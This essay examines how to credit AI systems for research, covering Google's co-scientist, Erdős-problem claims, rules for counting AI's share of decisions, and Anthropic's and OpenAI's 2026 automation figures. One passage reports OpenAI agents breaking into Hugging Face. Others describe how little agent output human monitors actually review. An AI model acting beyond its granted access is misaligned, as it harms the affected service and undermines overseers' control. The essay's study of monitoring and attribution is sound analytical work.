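Researchers can also deliberately use an unpublished result to test whether an AI system reaches the same answer. Google tested its AI co-scientist this way. The system is a set of agents, built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model, that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave it a question that his group had already answered in the laboratory but had not published. Google announced the outcome in February 2025.

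Penadés asked the co-scientist how stretches of bacterial DNA that spread by exploiting phages could turn up in many different species. Each phage usually infects only a narrow range of bacteria. The type of DNA he studies makes its own capsid, the shell that carries the DNA, but no tail, which a phage uses to attach to a bacterium and inject its DNA. His group had found that the capsids can join with tails from different phages, which lets the DNA enter different species. After two days, the co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was essentially the same explanation.

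Penadés told the BBC he was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not. Unlike Mestre, he had chosen the test and knew what he had given the system, and Google presented the result as matching a finding his group had already made.

*New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the system had been given a 2023 paper by Penadés's group, whose title already said that these elements steal phage tails to spread. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had been published in different places and that the system had put them together. Combining published pieces is a much smaller achievement than deducing the whole mechanism, though scientists often make progress that way.

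The 2023 paper lacked one step. The group had assumed that an element could only take tails from phages in the same cell, and later found that the capsids could pick up loose tails outside it. *New Scientist* suggested that the system may have reached the right answer because it missed the limitation that had held the researchers back. If so, its hypothesis was correct, but it had no good reason to reject the old assumption. Someone could test this by checking the system's reasoning for mentions of the limitation, or by rerunning it without access to the 2023 paper and seeing how often it still proposed tails from other species.

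Press reports compared the system's two days with the decade the group had spent on the problem. This is unfair to the group, whose decade included recognising the puzzle and doing the experiments that showed the answer was right. Penadés also gave the system a question he knew had an interesting answer, whereas researchers normally have to choose a question without knowing that.

The co-scientist also returned other hypotheses, and Penadés said that his group had begun working on one they had not considered. That hypothesis may be better evidence of a contribution than the famous match, because the group did not already have it, but it will be strong evidence only if the experiments support it.

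### Erdős problems that were already solved

A mathematical proof is easier to check than a biological hypothesis, but it can still be hard to find out whether someone has already proved the result. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them and marks which are open.

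In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The solutions came from published papers that GPT-5 had found. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called the post a dramatic misrepresentation and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

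Finding the papers was still useful, because a solution can appear in an article about something else, described in terms that a keyword search would miss. But the credit for solving those problems belongs to the people who published the solutions. GPT-5 contributed a literature search, which a developer could reasonably count as research work but not as a new idea.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and others have since kept a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates kinds of contribution that announcements tend to run together, and notes whether a result is complete or partial. Its main distinctions are roughly these:

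| Kind of contribution | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| An AI proof with no earlier proof known | A new solution, unless somebody finds an older one |
| An AI proof of something that people later find in the literature | An ability to prove the result, but no new result |
| Work by people and AI together | A contribution whose size depends on the exchange |
| A literature search | An ability to find and recognise an existing solution |
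| A formalisation, which rewrites a proof in a language that a computer can check | The proof is correct, whoever thought of it |

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 produced a proof for Problem 281 that at first looked like one of the clearest cases of an AI solving an open problem. A contributor to the website's discussion then noticed that the answer followed from theorems proved decades earlier. The model's proof was correct and took a different route, so it still counts as a solution, but no longer as the first.

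Credit can also depend on how a problem is worded. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős Problem 124 as it appeared on the site. Erdős had left out a condition in some of his papers, and without it the problem follows from a known result. The proof was valid, but for a much easier question than the one mathematicians had thought was open. Formal checking could not catch the omission of a condition Erdős had meant to include, because the computer confirmed only that the proof matched the statement as written.

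Problem 728 is a stronger case. GPT-5.2 produced an argument, and Aristotle turned it into a form that a computer could check. In January 2026, Tao described the solution as more or less autonomous, but noted that the AI had received some feedback after a first attempt, that people had to reconstruct what the ambiguous problem was supposed to ask, and that the literature contained similar results with similar proofs. This description is more informative than a label such as "AI-solved".

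Any total taken from the record needs a date, because it can change when someone finishes a proof or finds an old one. The totals are also a poor basis for estimating success rates, because people are much more likely to report successes than failures and the problems vary widely in difficulty. Few people had seriously tried some of them, while experts have failed to solve others for decades.

### Evidence to collect before giving credit

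Anyone who credits an AI system with an idea needs to know what material the system had. In the enzyme dispute, that includes the model's training data, which a provenance record doesn't cover. A company could add the training data's cutoff date to the record and let an outside reviewer search the data after a credible complaint. Researchers with unpublished results could protect themselves by depositing a dated copy with a library or a trusted colleague before sharing the results with any AI system.

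Anyone who says that an idea is new should also say who searched for earlier versions, where they looked and when. Claude searched the literature before it reported ART, but no search of published papers would have found Mestre's drafts. Such a search would also miss ideas that started in an AI developer's internal memos, such as the two that the agent had read in the invented project, but the developer can search those memos itself.

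People chose the question in all three cases. Anthropic's scientists chose reverse transcriptases, Penadés chose a puzzle that he had already solved, and Erdős wrote his problems decades before anyone gave them to a model. These cases are therefore evidence of how well AI systems answer questions that experts consider worth asking, but they reveal very little about whether the systems can choose such questions themselves. Even the evidence about answering is incomplete without the failures. If Anthropic's group had given its agents ten other enzyme families and the agents had found nothing in any of them, the scientists' choice of reverse transcriptases would deserve much more of the credit than if the agents had found something in all ten.

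## Turning attributed decisions into a percentage

A company that knows who made every research decision in a project still needs rules for turning that list into a percentage. Reasonable rules can give very different results, as the eight decisions in the invented project show.

### One project, many percentages

The agent clearly made three of the decisions. It set the controls (decision 4), launched the 40 small runs (5) and stopped 12 of them early (6). The researcher clearly made two, the original question (1) and the scale-up (8). The hypothesis (2), the choice of experiment (3) and the interpretation (7) were joint.

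If the company credits joint decisions to the researcher, the agent made three of the eight decisions, or 37.5%. If it splits each joint decision in half, the agent's share is 4.5 out of 8, or 56.25%. If it credits all joint decisions to the agent, the share is 75%.

These figures count the controls as one decision, but the agent had to fix the model size, the learning rate, the length of each run, the number of repeats and the maths test, among other things. If the company counts the controls as ten decisions, the project has 17 decisions and the agent made 12 of them alone. Its share is then 70.6% if joint decisions go to the researcher and 88.2% if they go to the agent, although the project hasn't changed. If the company instead splits the scale-up into ten decisions, such as when to start the run, how often to test the model and when to give up on it, the agent's share falls to between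 17.6% and 35.3%.

The company could also weight each decision by the computing power it authorised. The agent committed 2,000 GPU-hours with its launch and the researcher committed 98,000 with the scale-up, so the agent's share is 2%.

| Rule | Agent's share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint decisions go to the researcher | 37.5% | How often does the agent decide alone? |
| Joint decisions are split in half | 56.25% | How is the deciding divided, if joint decisions are even splits? |
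| Joint decisions go to the agent | 75% | How often does the agent have a part in deciding? |
| The controls count as ten choices | 70.6% to 88.2% | Who makes most of the individual choices, large and small? |
| Decisions are weighted by GPU-hours | 2% | Who commits the computing power? |

The 2% would be useful to someone who worries about agents using large amounts of computing power without approval. It doesn't show where ideas come from, because six of the eight decisions authorised no computing power and so have no weight. The figure would still be 2% if the agent had chosen the question, formed the hypothesis and interpreted the results without help. It also depends on who gets credit for runs the agent launched under a general rule. If the company credits them to the manager who set that rule, the agent's share is zero.

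A forecaster of AI progress would instead want to weight each decision by how much it improved the final model. The table has no row for this weighting because nobody could have filled it in when the decisions were made.

### Ideas have no standard unit

The share of code written by AI also depends on definitions, but much less than the share of decisions does. In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into its codebase, while the company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more. The higher figure includes scripts and experimental code. The lower one is conservative partly because some of the lines not attributed to Claude were generated automatically rather than written by people. The two figures are about ten points apart, whereas the counts for the invented project range from 17.6% to 88.2%.

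Two people who list the decisions in a transcript will probably get different totals, unlike two people who count the lines in a file. Asking whether a different choice would have changed the project's direction excludes trivial choices, but it doesn't help with the controls, where any of the ten settings could have spoiled the comparison.

Measuring ideas by their length is no substitute for counting them, because a short idea can be the most valuable one. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks improving the design of an image-recognition model. It proposed roughly 100 changes, tested them one at a time and kept those that raised accuracy. The most valuable change was adding a feedforward layer, a standard component that processes each part of the input separately, to every block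 of the network. This takes one sentence to propose and usually a few lines of code to write.

A count of decisions would also give an odd picture of this project. The agent chose all of the roughly 100 hypotheses, and Safdar and Saadeldin list nine human interventions, so the agent's share is about 92%. But the nine include writing the original brief, moving to harder datasets and ending the project. Another gave the agent access to the research literature and permission to change code, after which the share of its hypotheses that involved a code change rose from 5% to 76%. A count would give this intervention the same weight as one failed adjustment to the learning rate.

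A fixed list would make the percentage less arbitrary. The company could give each project one entry for each of the six types of research decision, however many choices of that type it contained. In the invented project, the agent would be credited with launches, the researcher would be credited with the question and the scale-up, and the hypothesis, choice of experiment and interpretation would be joint. The agent's share would be between 16.7% and 66.7%, and splitting the controls into ten choices would no longer change it. However, launches would count the same in a project with 200 of them as in a project with one.

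### Most proposals are never tried

Any percentage of ideas also depends on the denominator. Suppose that in one month a team's agents propose 950 ideas and its researchers propose 50. The team tests ten from each group, and one of the agents' ideas and four of the researchers' ideas lead to improvements. The AI's share is 95% of the ideas proposed, 50% of the ideas tested and 20% of the ideas that worked.

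The share of proposals is the easiest to inflate. Asking the agents for twice as many ideas the next month raises it from 95% to 97.4%, even if the team tests the same 20. Proposals are also a biased sample of what people and agents consider. An agent asked for ideas writes all of them down, while a researcher may think of a dozen and mention only one.

Long before AI agents, companies had more proposals than they could test. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, engineers proposed about a thousand changes a year and staff chose a subset for A/B tests, which show the old version of a product to some users and the new version to others, according to Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*. Counting only tested ideas gives a firmer denominator because each test leaves a record, but it omits whoever chose the ideas, who may have influenced the result more than whoever proposed them.

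### A few ideas account for most of the gain

Every count so far treats ideas as equally valuable, but the evidence is strongly against that. In the image-recognition project, accuracy on the main dataset rose from 69.67% to 96.59%, and one of the agent's ideas, the feedforward layer, accounted for 79.5% of the gain. The starting model was weak, so this idea partly filled a gap that most experts would have noticed. Accuracy points also understate later improvements, because each point is harder to gain as a model approaches 100%. Measured by the proportional fall in the error rate, on a log scale, the feedforward layer's share is still about 56%. This evidence comes from one project with one agent.

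Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in the history of language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of 3,360 between 2017 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated to the scale that developers used in 2023. Replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer (the basis of today's language models) accounts for a factor of 352. The discovery that developers had been using too little training data for the size of their models accounts for another factor of 3.7. Together the two make up 88% of the improvement on a log scale, and everything else comes to a factor of about 2.6.

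The extrapolation is long, since the largest models they trained had about 29 million parameters, and it covers only the initial training of language models. Anthropic takes a different view in its June essay, arguing that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. The two views are closer than they seem, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Much of its eventual value therefore depended on years of work by people who made larger training runs possible, and they might reasonably want some of the credit.

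The largest sample comes from Bing, where Azevedo and colleagues analysed about 1,500 experiments. The best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains, according to their research as quoted in a newsletter article, *The inequality of A/B testing*. Changes to a mature search engine differ from research ideas, but this example shows how much a share of ideas can differ from a share of gains. If people supplied the best 2% of ideas at a company with this distribution and AI systems supplied the other 98%, the AI systems would account for about 25% of the gains.

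### Gains that overlap, and gains that appear late

Weighting by value would also require the gains from separate ideas to add up, and often they don't. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold improvement from a set of innovations used together, whereas multiplying the innovations' individual effects predicted 21.7-fold. Innovations can overlap by fixing the same weakness.

Suppose an agent's idea makes training twice as efficient, a researcher's idea makes it four times as efficient, and the two together make it six times as efficient instead of eight. On a log scale, the agent's idea gets 39% of the credit if the team adopted it first, but only 23% if the team adopted it second. The team could average the two orders, which gives 31%. With ten ideas there are more than three million orders, and measuring even a modest number of combinations would take a lot of computing power.

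Nobody can use value as a weight until it is known, which can take months. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) gave 43 researchers one idea each to turn into a short research project. A language model had generated 24 of the ideas and human experts had written 19. The researchers spent about 100 hours each, and other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Reviewers had also scored the ideas before anyone tried them.

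| Overall score, out of 10 | Before the project | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before the projects and lower afterwards, though the later difference was not statistically significant when the researchers treated each idea as one data point. The AI supplied 56% of the ideas, or 60% if they are weighted by their scores before the projects and 52% if weighted by their scores afterwards. These shares differ little because a ten-point scale can't score an idea in proportion if it is a hundred times better than average. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current systems, so the comparison between AI and people is out of date. The more lasting finding is that the early scores were mostly weak predictors of the later ones, for both human and AI ideas.

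The value of an idea can even change from positive to negative. In the image-recognition project, the agent gained 0.46 points by removing a technique that randomly skips parts of the network during training. When the team moved to a larger model and a harder dataset, the same change lowered the score by 0.60 points. A percentage weighted by value would therefore need a date, and the company would have to revise it as results came in.

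### When proposals are cheap

AI systems make it easy to have ideas, so choosing between them may become the harder part of research. By June, Anthropic had far more new ideas than it could pursue. It expects the important question to become which experiments are worth running, since running them now takes little human time but still takes computing power. If that is right, the share of selections attributed to AI would be more informative than the share of ideas, because ideas are becoming plentiful. Whether better selection would speed up AI progress is a separate question.

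The Bing research gives a reason to doubt that selection always matters so much. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues argue in the published version of *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020) that when most gains come from rare successes, a company should run many small tests rather than a few large ones. In the earlier version, they estimated that Bing could run 20% more experiments if it stopped screening ideas before testing, and that its gains would rise almost in proportion. A small test is enough to identify a huge success, so the company can choose ideas by their test results. This could work for experiments on small models that need little compute, but a company can't try every idea in a run that takes 98,000 GPU-hours.

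Measuring selection also raises the problem of units again. One approach measures how far each party narrows the field. If an agent cuts 1,000 proposals to a shortlist of 20 and a person picks one, the agent has narrowed the field 50-fold and the person 20-fold. On a log scale, the agent did 57% of the narrowing. But if the agent had generated 10,000 proposals, mostly bad ones, and produced the same shortlist, its share would be 67%, because it would get credit for discarding more of its own poor ideas.

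### Counting only expensive decisions

A compute threshold can determine which decisions count towards the percentage, as well as which ones need a log entry. Splitting a decision into ten small ones then doesn't add to the count. In the invented project, a threshold of 1,000 GPU-hours leaves one decision by the agent and one by the researcher, so the agent's share is 50%. A threshold of 5,000 GPU-hours leaves only the researcher's decision to scale up, so the agent's share is zero.

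Chan and colleagues propose a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as launching or scaling up training runs, dividing computing power between teams and deploying models. A company could add the survey to the sign-off it already requires for these decisions. Staff would tick every statement that applied, for example:

- the AI generated options that people chose from;
- the AI supplied analysis that informed the decision;
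- people adopted the AI's recommendation without much change;
- the AI raised a concern that changed the decision.

They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people oversaw it. This is better than asking who made the decision, because it doesn't force staff to name one party. In the invented project, the researcher would tick the statement about analysis, since the agent drafted the conclusion behind the scale-up. The answers would still be subjective, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers might understate the AI's part to protect their reputations.

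The serious weakness of a threshold is that good ideas can take little computing power to test. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing power used to develop 36 innovations in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A quarter of them took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and needed no full training run. About half would have been possible with no more computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model by current standards.

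The Transformer experiments would have fallen below the threshold. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 11 GPU-hours at the speed he assumes for an H100, a standard AI chip. Real training runs well below peak speed, but even at a third of it the total would be only 33 GPU-hours. On the slower chips the researchers used in 2017, the same work would have taken over 1,000 GPU-hours, so a threshold should be set in operations, not hours.

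Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts because they include only the experiments that the papers report. Many of the ideas also needed much larger tests later, which could cross the threshold. But the log entry for a large test records who decided to trust the idea, who may not be the person who had it. A threshold is therefore a good way to count who controls resources, but not who has ideas. The ten-week image-recognition project used about 2,400 GPU-hours in total, so at most two of its roughly 130 substantial runs could have passed a threshold of 1,000 GPU-hours.

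### Tracing a sample of projects

A company could instead choose some projects at random and have reviewers from outside the team use the logs to trace each result back through the decisions it depended on. In the invented project, they would start with the new data order in the large run and work back to the question about maths scores. They might leave out decision 6 if the 12 stopped runs had no effect on the conclusion. The agent's share would then be between two and five of seven decisions, or 28.6% to 71.4%.

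The reviewers need a rule for how far back to trace decisions. The researcher asked about maths scores because somebody had decided to add code to the training data, and that decision had a reason too. Barnett similarly counted only the paper that introduced each innovation, leaving out the work it built on. Stopping at the project's question is arbitrary but easy to apply consistently. The sample also has to include abandoned projects. If reviewers start only from successes, an agent with one good idea and 99 bad ones will look as reliable as a researcher whose only idea was good.

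Sampling works quite well for counts. If the agent's share varies between projects with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average from a random sample of 50 projects is accurate to within about seven points, before any errors in attribution. Sampling works badly for value because a few ideas can produce most of the gains. At Bing, the top 2% of ideas produced about three-quarters of the gains, and a random sample of 50 ideas has a 36% chance of including none of them. A company that wants to know where its gains came from should also trace all of its largest improvements and report those results separately from the random sample.

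### Publishing a range

The simplest fix is to publish the number of decisions made by people, by AI systems and by both together. For the invented project these are two, three and three, so readers can work out that the AI share ranges from 37.5% to 75%, depending on how joint decisions are counted. The width of the range is the share of joint decisions, which can't simply be attributed to people or AI alone. It is not a margin of error, and better logging would not necessarily narrow it.

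A range still depends on what counts as one decision. Counting the controls as ten choices moves the range to between 70.6% and 88.2%, which barely overlaps with the original. A company would need to publish its counting rules, keep them fixed from year to year, and recalculate the old figures whenever it changed them. Otherwise a rise in the AI's share could come entirely from a new version of the classifier that lists more small choices.

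If people and agents come to share almost every decision, the range will widen to nearly 0% to 100%. Separate counts for each type of decision would still be useful. In the invented project, the agent made both launch decisions and the researcher made the only scale-up decision, and readers would learn more about who is in control from that than from any overall percentage. The company would have to publish six rows instead of one number, and newspapers would probably quote the most striking row.

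## What Anthropic and OpenAI report about AI-led research

Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on AI's part in their own research within eleven days of each other in September 2026. Both used Epoch AI's work from that June. Anthropic used the scale for rating how far AI has automated a task, and OpenAI used the division of research work into six kinds, so their figures measure different things.

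### Epoch AI's automation levels

Epoch AI rated each of its sixty-odd research tasks from 0 to 5, based on how far its staff thought current AI systems automated the task.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All of the task |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The task, in the same way as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Most of the task, and a review of everything the AI produces |
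| 3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task, under close direction | Make the calls and stitch the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Most of the task from start to finish, given a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The scale combines how much of the work AI does with how closely people direct it. The two usually change together, but ideas are an exception. Brainstorming appears at level 1, among the uses that don't change how people do the work. If a researcher asks an agent for possible causes, pursues one of its suggestions and does everything else alone, the task would probably be rated 1 or 2, even if that suggestion determined the next three months of research.

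The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is also hard to apply. In the invented project on maths scores, the researcher accepted the agent's top-ranked experiment and later asked for another control. The same work by the agent could be level 3 if the researcher is described as making the calls, or level 4 if the researcher is described as supervising and correcting the course.

Epoch AI gave tasks that need research taste the same kind of rating as other tasks. It had no test of taste, and its staff relied on their own judgement, which they call quite subjective. They divided these tasks more finely, following their general rule of splitting a task if AI might automate its parts at very different times. This lets a reader who disagrees with a rating dispute one specific choice.

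Splitting tasks more finely also changes any total, just as counting the controls as ten decisions did in the invented project. Epoch AI hopes a better version of the list could yield a figure that forecasters can follow over time, but it doesn't yet know which tasks AI would have to automate before progress sped up sharply. Ten minor tasks at level 4 might matter less than one task that requires research taste.

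### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Epoch AI used a scale to rate what AI could do for researchers in general. Anthropic used the same scale to rate what Claude was doing within the company, and published the result on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well it oversees agents and how it divides its computing power.

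Anthropic calls the index a prototype. It started from the company's internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and used its own models to rate how far Claude had automated the work. According to Mint, the results were as follows:

- Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026, meaning that this share was at level 4.
- By August the share was 26%.
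- More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, so people and Claude were collaborating on roughly two-thirds of it.
- Claude was not at level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

These figures are much more informative than a code share because a rater has to consider how closely people directed the work. But by definition, level 4 work starts with a high-level request to Claude, so the 26% is an estimate of how often Claude could take a request and do most of what followed. Whoever made the request, normally a person, had already chosen the question or at least the goal.

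According to Mint, Anthropic describes level 5 as the point at which an AI system would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without people. Level 4 does not include identifying the problem, but an agent might still choose the hypothesis, the experiments and the interpretation in a level 4 project. The index is therefore compatible with Claude making a great many research decisions, but it can't be used to count them.

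A request can also come from another agent. When a lead agent passes a task to a subordinate, the subordinate's transcript might look like level 4 work, with a high-level request at the top and a supervisor at the end, even though both were software. Whether a rater would catch this depends on how much of the chain is in the records it reads. When rating a subordinate agent's work, it helps to know how far up the chain the nearest person was.

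Press reports made the 26% sound like more than this. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the research as "driven by" Claude. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, described a possible shift to AI leading by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. That shift is a reasonable concern, but an agent can reach level 4 without choosing any direction. For example, an engineer who asks Claude to make a data pipeline twice as fast, and approves the result the next morning, has handed over a level 4 task.

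### How far to trust the 26%

The most obvious objection is that Claude was rating Claude's work. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method. The February figure is somewhat reassuring, since a rater that assigned level 4 too readily would probably have produced a figure above 1% that month.

A subtler problem is that the index depends on what people and agents write about their work, and writing habits change. In February, an engineer who fixed a data loader with Claude might have written "I fixed the data loader". By August, the same engineer might have written "Claude fixed the data loader", or let Claude post the update itself. This change could explain some of the rise from under 1% to 26%, though it seems unlikely to explain most of it. Anthropic could check by having people rate a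 few hundred pieces of work from each month using the session transcripts instead of the messages about them.

The share of work that AI leads also depends on how tasks are weighted, which matters particularly for research. Suppose a project used to take 10 hours of deciding and 90 hours of building. Agents now lead the building, and people spend only 10 hours supervising it. AI leads 90% of the project if tasks are weighted by the old hours, but 50% if they are weighted by the hours people spend now. The 26% can be compared with another company's figure only if both companies used the same weights.

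The speed of the rise is also easy to misread, because the index reports the share of work above a threshold. If tasks are spread along the scale in a bell curve that moves up at a steady rate, very few cross into level 4 at first, and then many cross at about the same time. If the February share was exactly 1% and the curve moves as far in the next six months as in the last six, the share will reach about 85% in February 2027. A straight line through the same two points gives 51%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Both extrapolations above are roughly consistent with the first part of his forecast. The second part requires work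 to move from level 4 to level 5, where Anthropic has reported none, so its data contain no trend to extend.

The difference between levels 4 and 5 also depends on whether supervision actually happens. Anthropic has a second monitoring system that examines transcripts after agents have acted. Mint reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of the most serious cases. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand. Together, these figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see about one in every 1 to 2 million through this system.

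These numbers show that nobody could be reading most of what agents write, but they don't measure supervision of research, because researchers also read their own agents' output. If a person approves an agent's conclusion without reading how the agent reached it, the work still formally counts as level 4, and a rater that sees "looks good, merge it" in Slack can't tell how carefully that person looked. Some of the 26% may already be close to level 5 in practice. Reporting how often supervisors changed or rejected what Claude produced would be more informative.

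Anthropic also reported that in one week in July, safety work received about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part it classes as AI-driven. This suggests that agents' share of the work varies considerably between fields of research, which one overall percentage doesn't show. A breakdown by Epoch AI's six kinds of work would help even more, because the 26% could be almost entirely building and running, or it could include a fair amount of deciding. Agents would have much more influence over the direction of Anthropic's research in the second case.

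### OpenAI's research figures

OpenAI's post of 6 September has no single index. Its main figures come from logs of coding agents, mostly OpenAI's own Codex.

| Measure | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Agents' running time, mid-August | 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour |
| Cost of agents, mid-August | Over $600 a day for the median researcher and over $7,000 at the 90th percentile, at the prices customers pay |
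| Experiments per active experimenter | In August, the highest since tracking began in January 2025 |
| Agents' output, by Epoch AI's six kinds of work | All kinds grew from January to August, and high-level planning stayed "a minimal fraction" |
| Successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | Over half involved at least one human intervention |

eWeek noted that 3.1 workdays may sound like extra researchers. It is closer to a measure of how long the software was switched on. A workday in this calculation is eight hours, so 3.1 of them is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. An agent that watches a training run from six in the evening until ten the next morning logs two workdays, even if nothing happens. At the November figure of 5.7, there were nearly two agents per person running around the clock.

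Usage also varies widely around the average. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than ten times as much as the median researcher, and OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The average could double because a few hundred heavy users started leaving agents on overnight. OpenAI has nonetheless repeated the figure in *The work now within reach*, a post for business customers about what they can do with more capable models.

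The rise in experiments per person is more relevant to attribution. Either people are choosing more experiments than before or agents are choosing some of them, but the count doesn't show which. A researcher who used to test one learning rate might now let an agent try eight, which raises the number of runs without adding a new idea. OpenAI also notes that its computing power has grown significantly since 2025, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

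### Why token shares understate decisions

OpenAI sorted the tokens that its agents produced into Epoch AI's six kinds of work. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. It kept growing, and technical help and the monitoring of runs also rose noticeably. High-level planning had a small share, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities. This is weak evidence, though, because a decision takes very few tokens.

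In the invented project, the agent might have used 500 tokens to propose that data order was the cause and to rank six experiments. Its scripts, settings, monitoring notes and draft conclusion could come to 50,000. Planning would then be about 1% of its output, even though the agent formed the hypothesis and ranked the winning experiment first. Choosing the question too might have added 50 tokens, and the share would still be about 1%. A company could hand all of its planning to agents and barely change this measure.

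Planning can also happen during work that a classifier labels as something else. An agent fixing a script may notice that a comparison is unfair and change the design, and the tokens could be counted as code. Technical help, which is growing, may also include planning. OpenAI reports that researchers are posting less in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for support, and that one team has stopped holding troubleshooting office hours. Researchers presumably take those questions to agents now. Someone who asks why a run failed may learn something that changes the next experiment, and a colleague who gave that answer would have had some part in the decision.

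Token shares also leave out everything people contribute. If a researcher spends a week thinking about what to study and then types one line, that week adds no agent tokens. The share therefore measures how much of the agents' output is planning, but not how planning is split between people and agents. A classifier that assigns each decision to the person or the agent, like the one Anthropic applied to Claude Code sessions, would be better suited to measuring that split, despite its errors.

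### Interventions and the "research intern"

The figures on interventions are the most relevant to who directs the research. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July for several task lengths. But over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group involved at least one intervention, and OpenAI writes that agents still need significant steering, especially on more complex tasks.

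The classifier covers only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, leaving out uncertain cases. This makes sense for measuring success, but it probably removes many of the tasks that need research taste. It is easy to check whether a script runs, but it may take a year to learn whether an agent picked the right problem, if that ever becomes clear. The success rates are therefore mostly evidence about well-defined work, which is also the kind of work in OpenAI's definition of an "automated research intern".

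An intervention could be "use the other cluster" or "you're testing the wrong hypothesis", but only the second changes the direction of the research. If a person doesn't intervene, they may have agreed with every step or may not have looked. OpenAI could make the figure more useful by sorting interventions into corrections to the goal, the method, the interpretation and practical details. Fewer corrections to the goal would suggest either that agents had become better at choosing what to do or that researchers had stopped checking.

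Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI set the intern goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the grade. The criticism is fair, and it matters because OpenAI's definition is loose. The definition refers to tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while the intervention figure above is for tasks of a day or less. However, OpenAI also disclosed unfavorable results, including how often people had to step in, which it could have left out if it only wanted to announce a success.

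OpenAI says that people still choose the priorities, pick out the ideas and results worth following up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy. This covers most of the types of research decision that matter, but it is the company's own assertion, and the table has no figures to check it against. There is better evidence for the decisions on scaling, pausing and deployment, because OpenAI described people making such decisions that summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It added restrictions in August when early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities.

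In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. Managers imposed the restrictions but did not decide how the freed capacity was used. OpenAI attributes the shift to researchers finding other uses for the hardware, but its figures don't show how many of those uses an agent had suggested.

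OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says that its logs cover most but not all use of agents. It also expects overall progress to be slower than these metrics suggest, because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of researchers' time and hold back the rest. If choosing what to work on is one of those tasks, the fastest-growing figures are the least informative about it.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey

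A company can also ask its researchers how much its AI systems do, as Anthropic did for its February 2026 Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May, with access to some non-public material.

METR agreed with the conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report to go on. It agreed because of its own evaluations of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research. A large part of its objection to the evidence concerned the survey's sample size, wording and overly coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also miscounted one missing answer as a "no".

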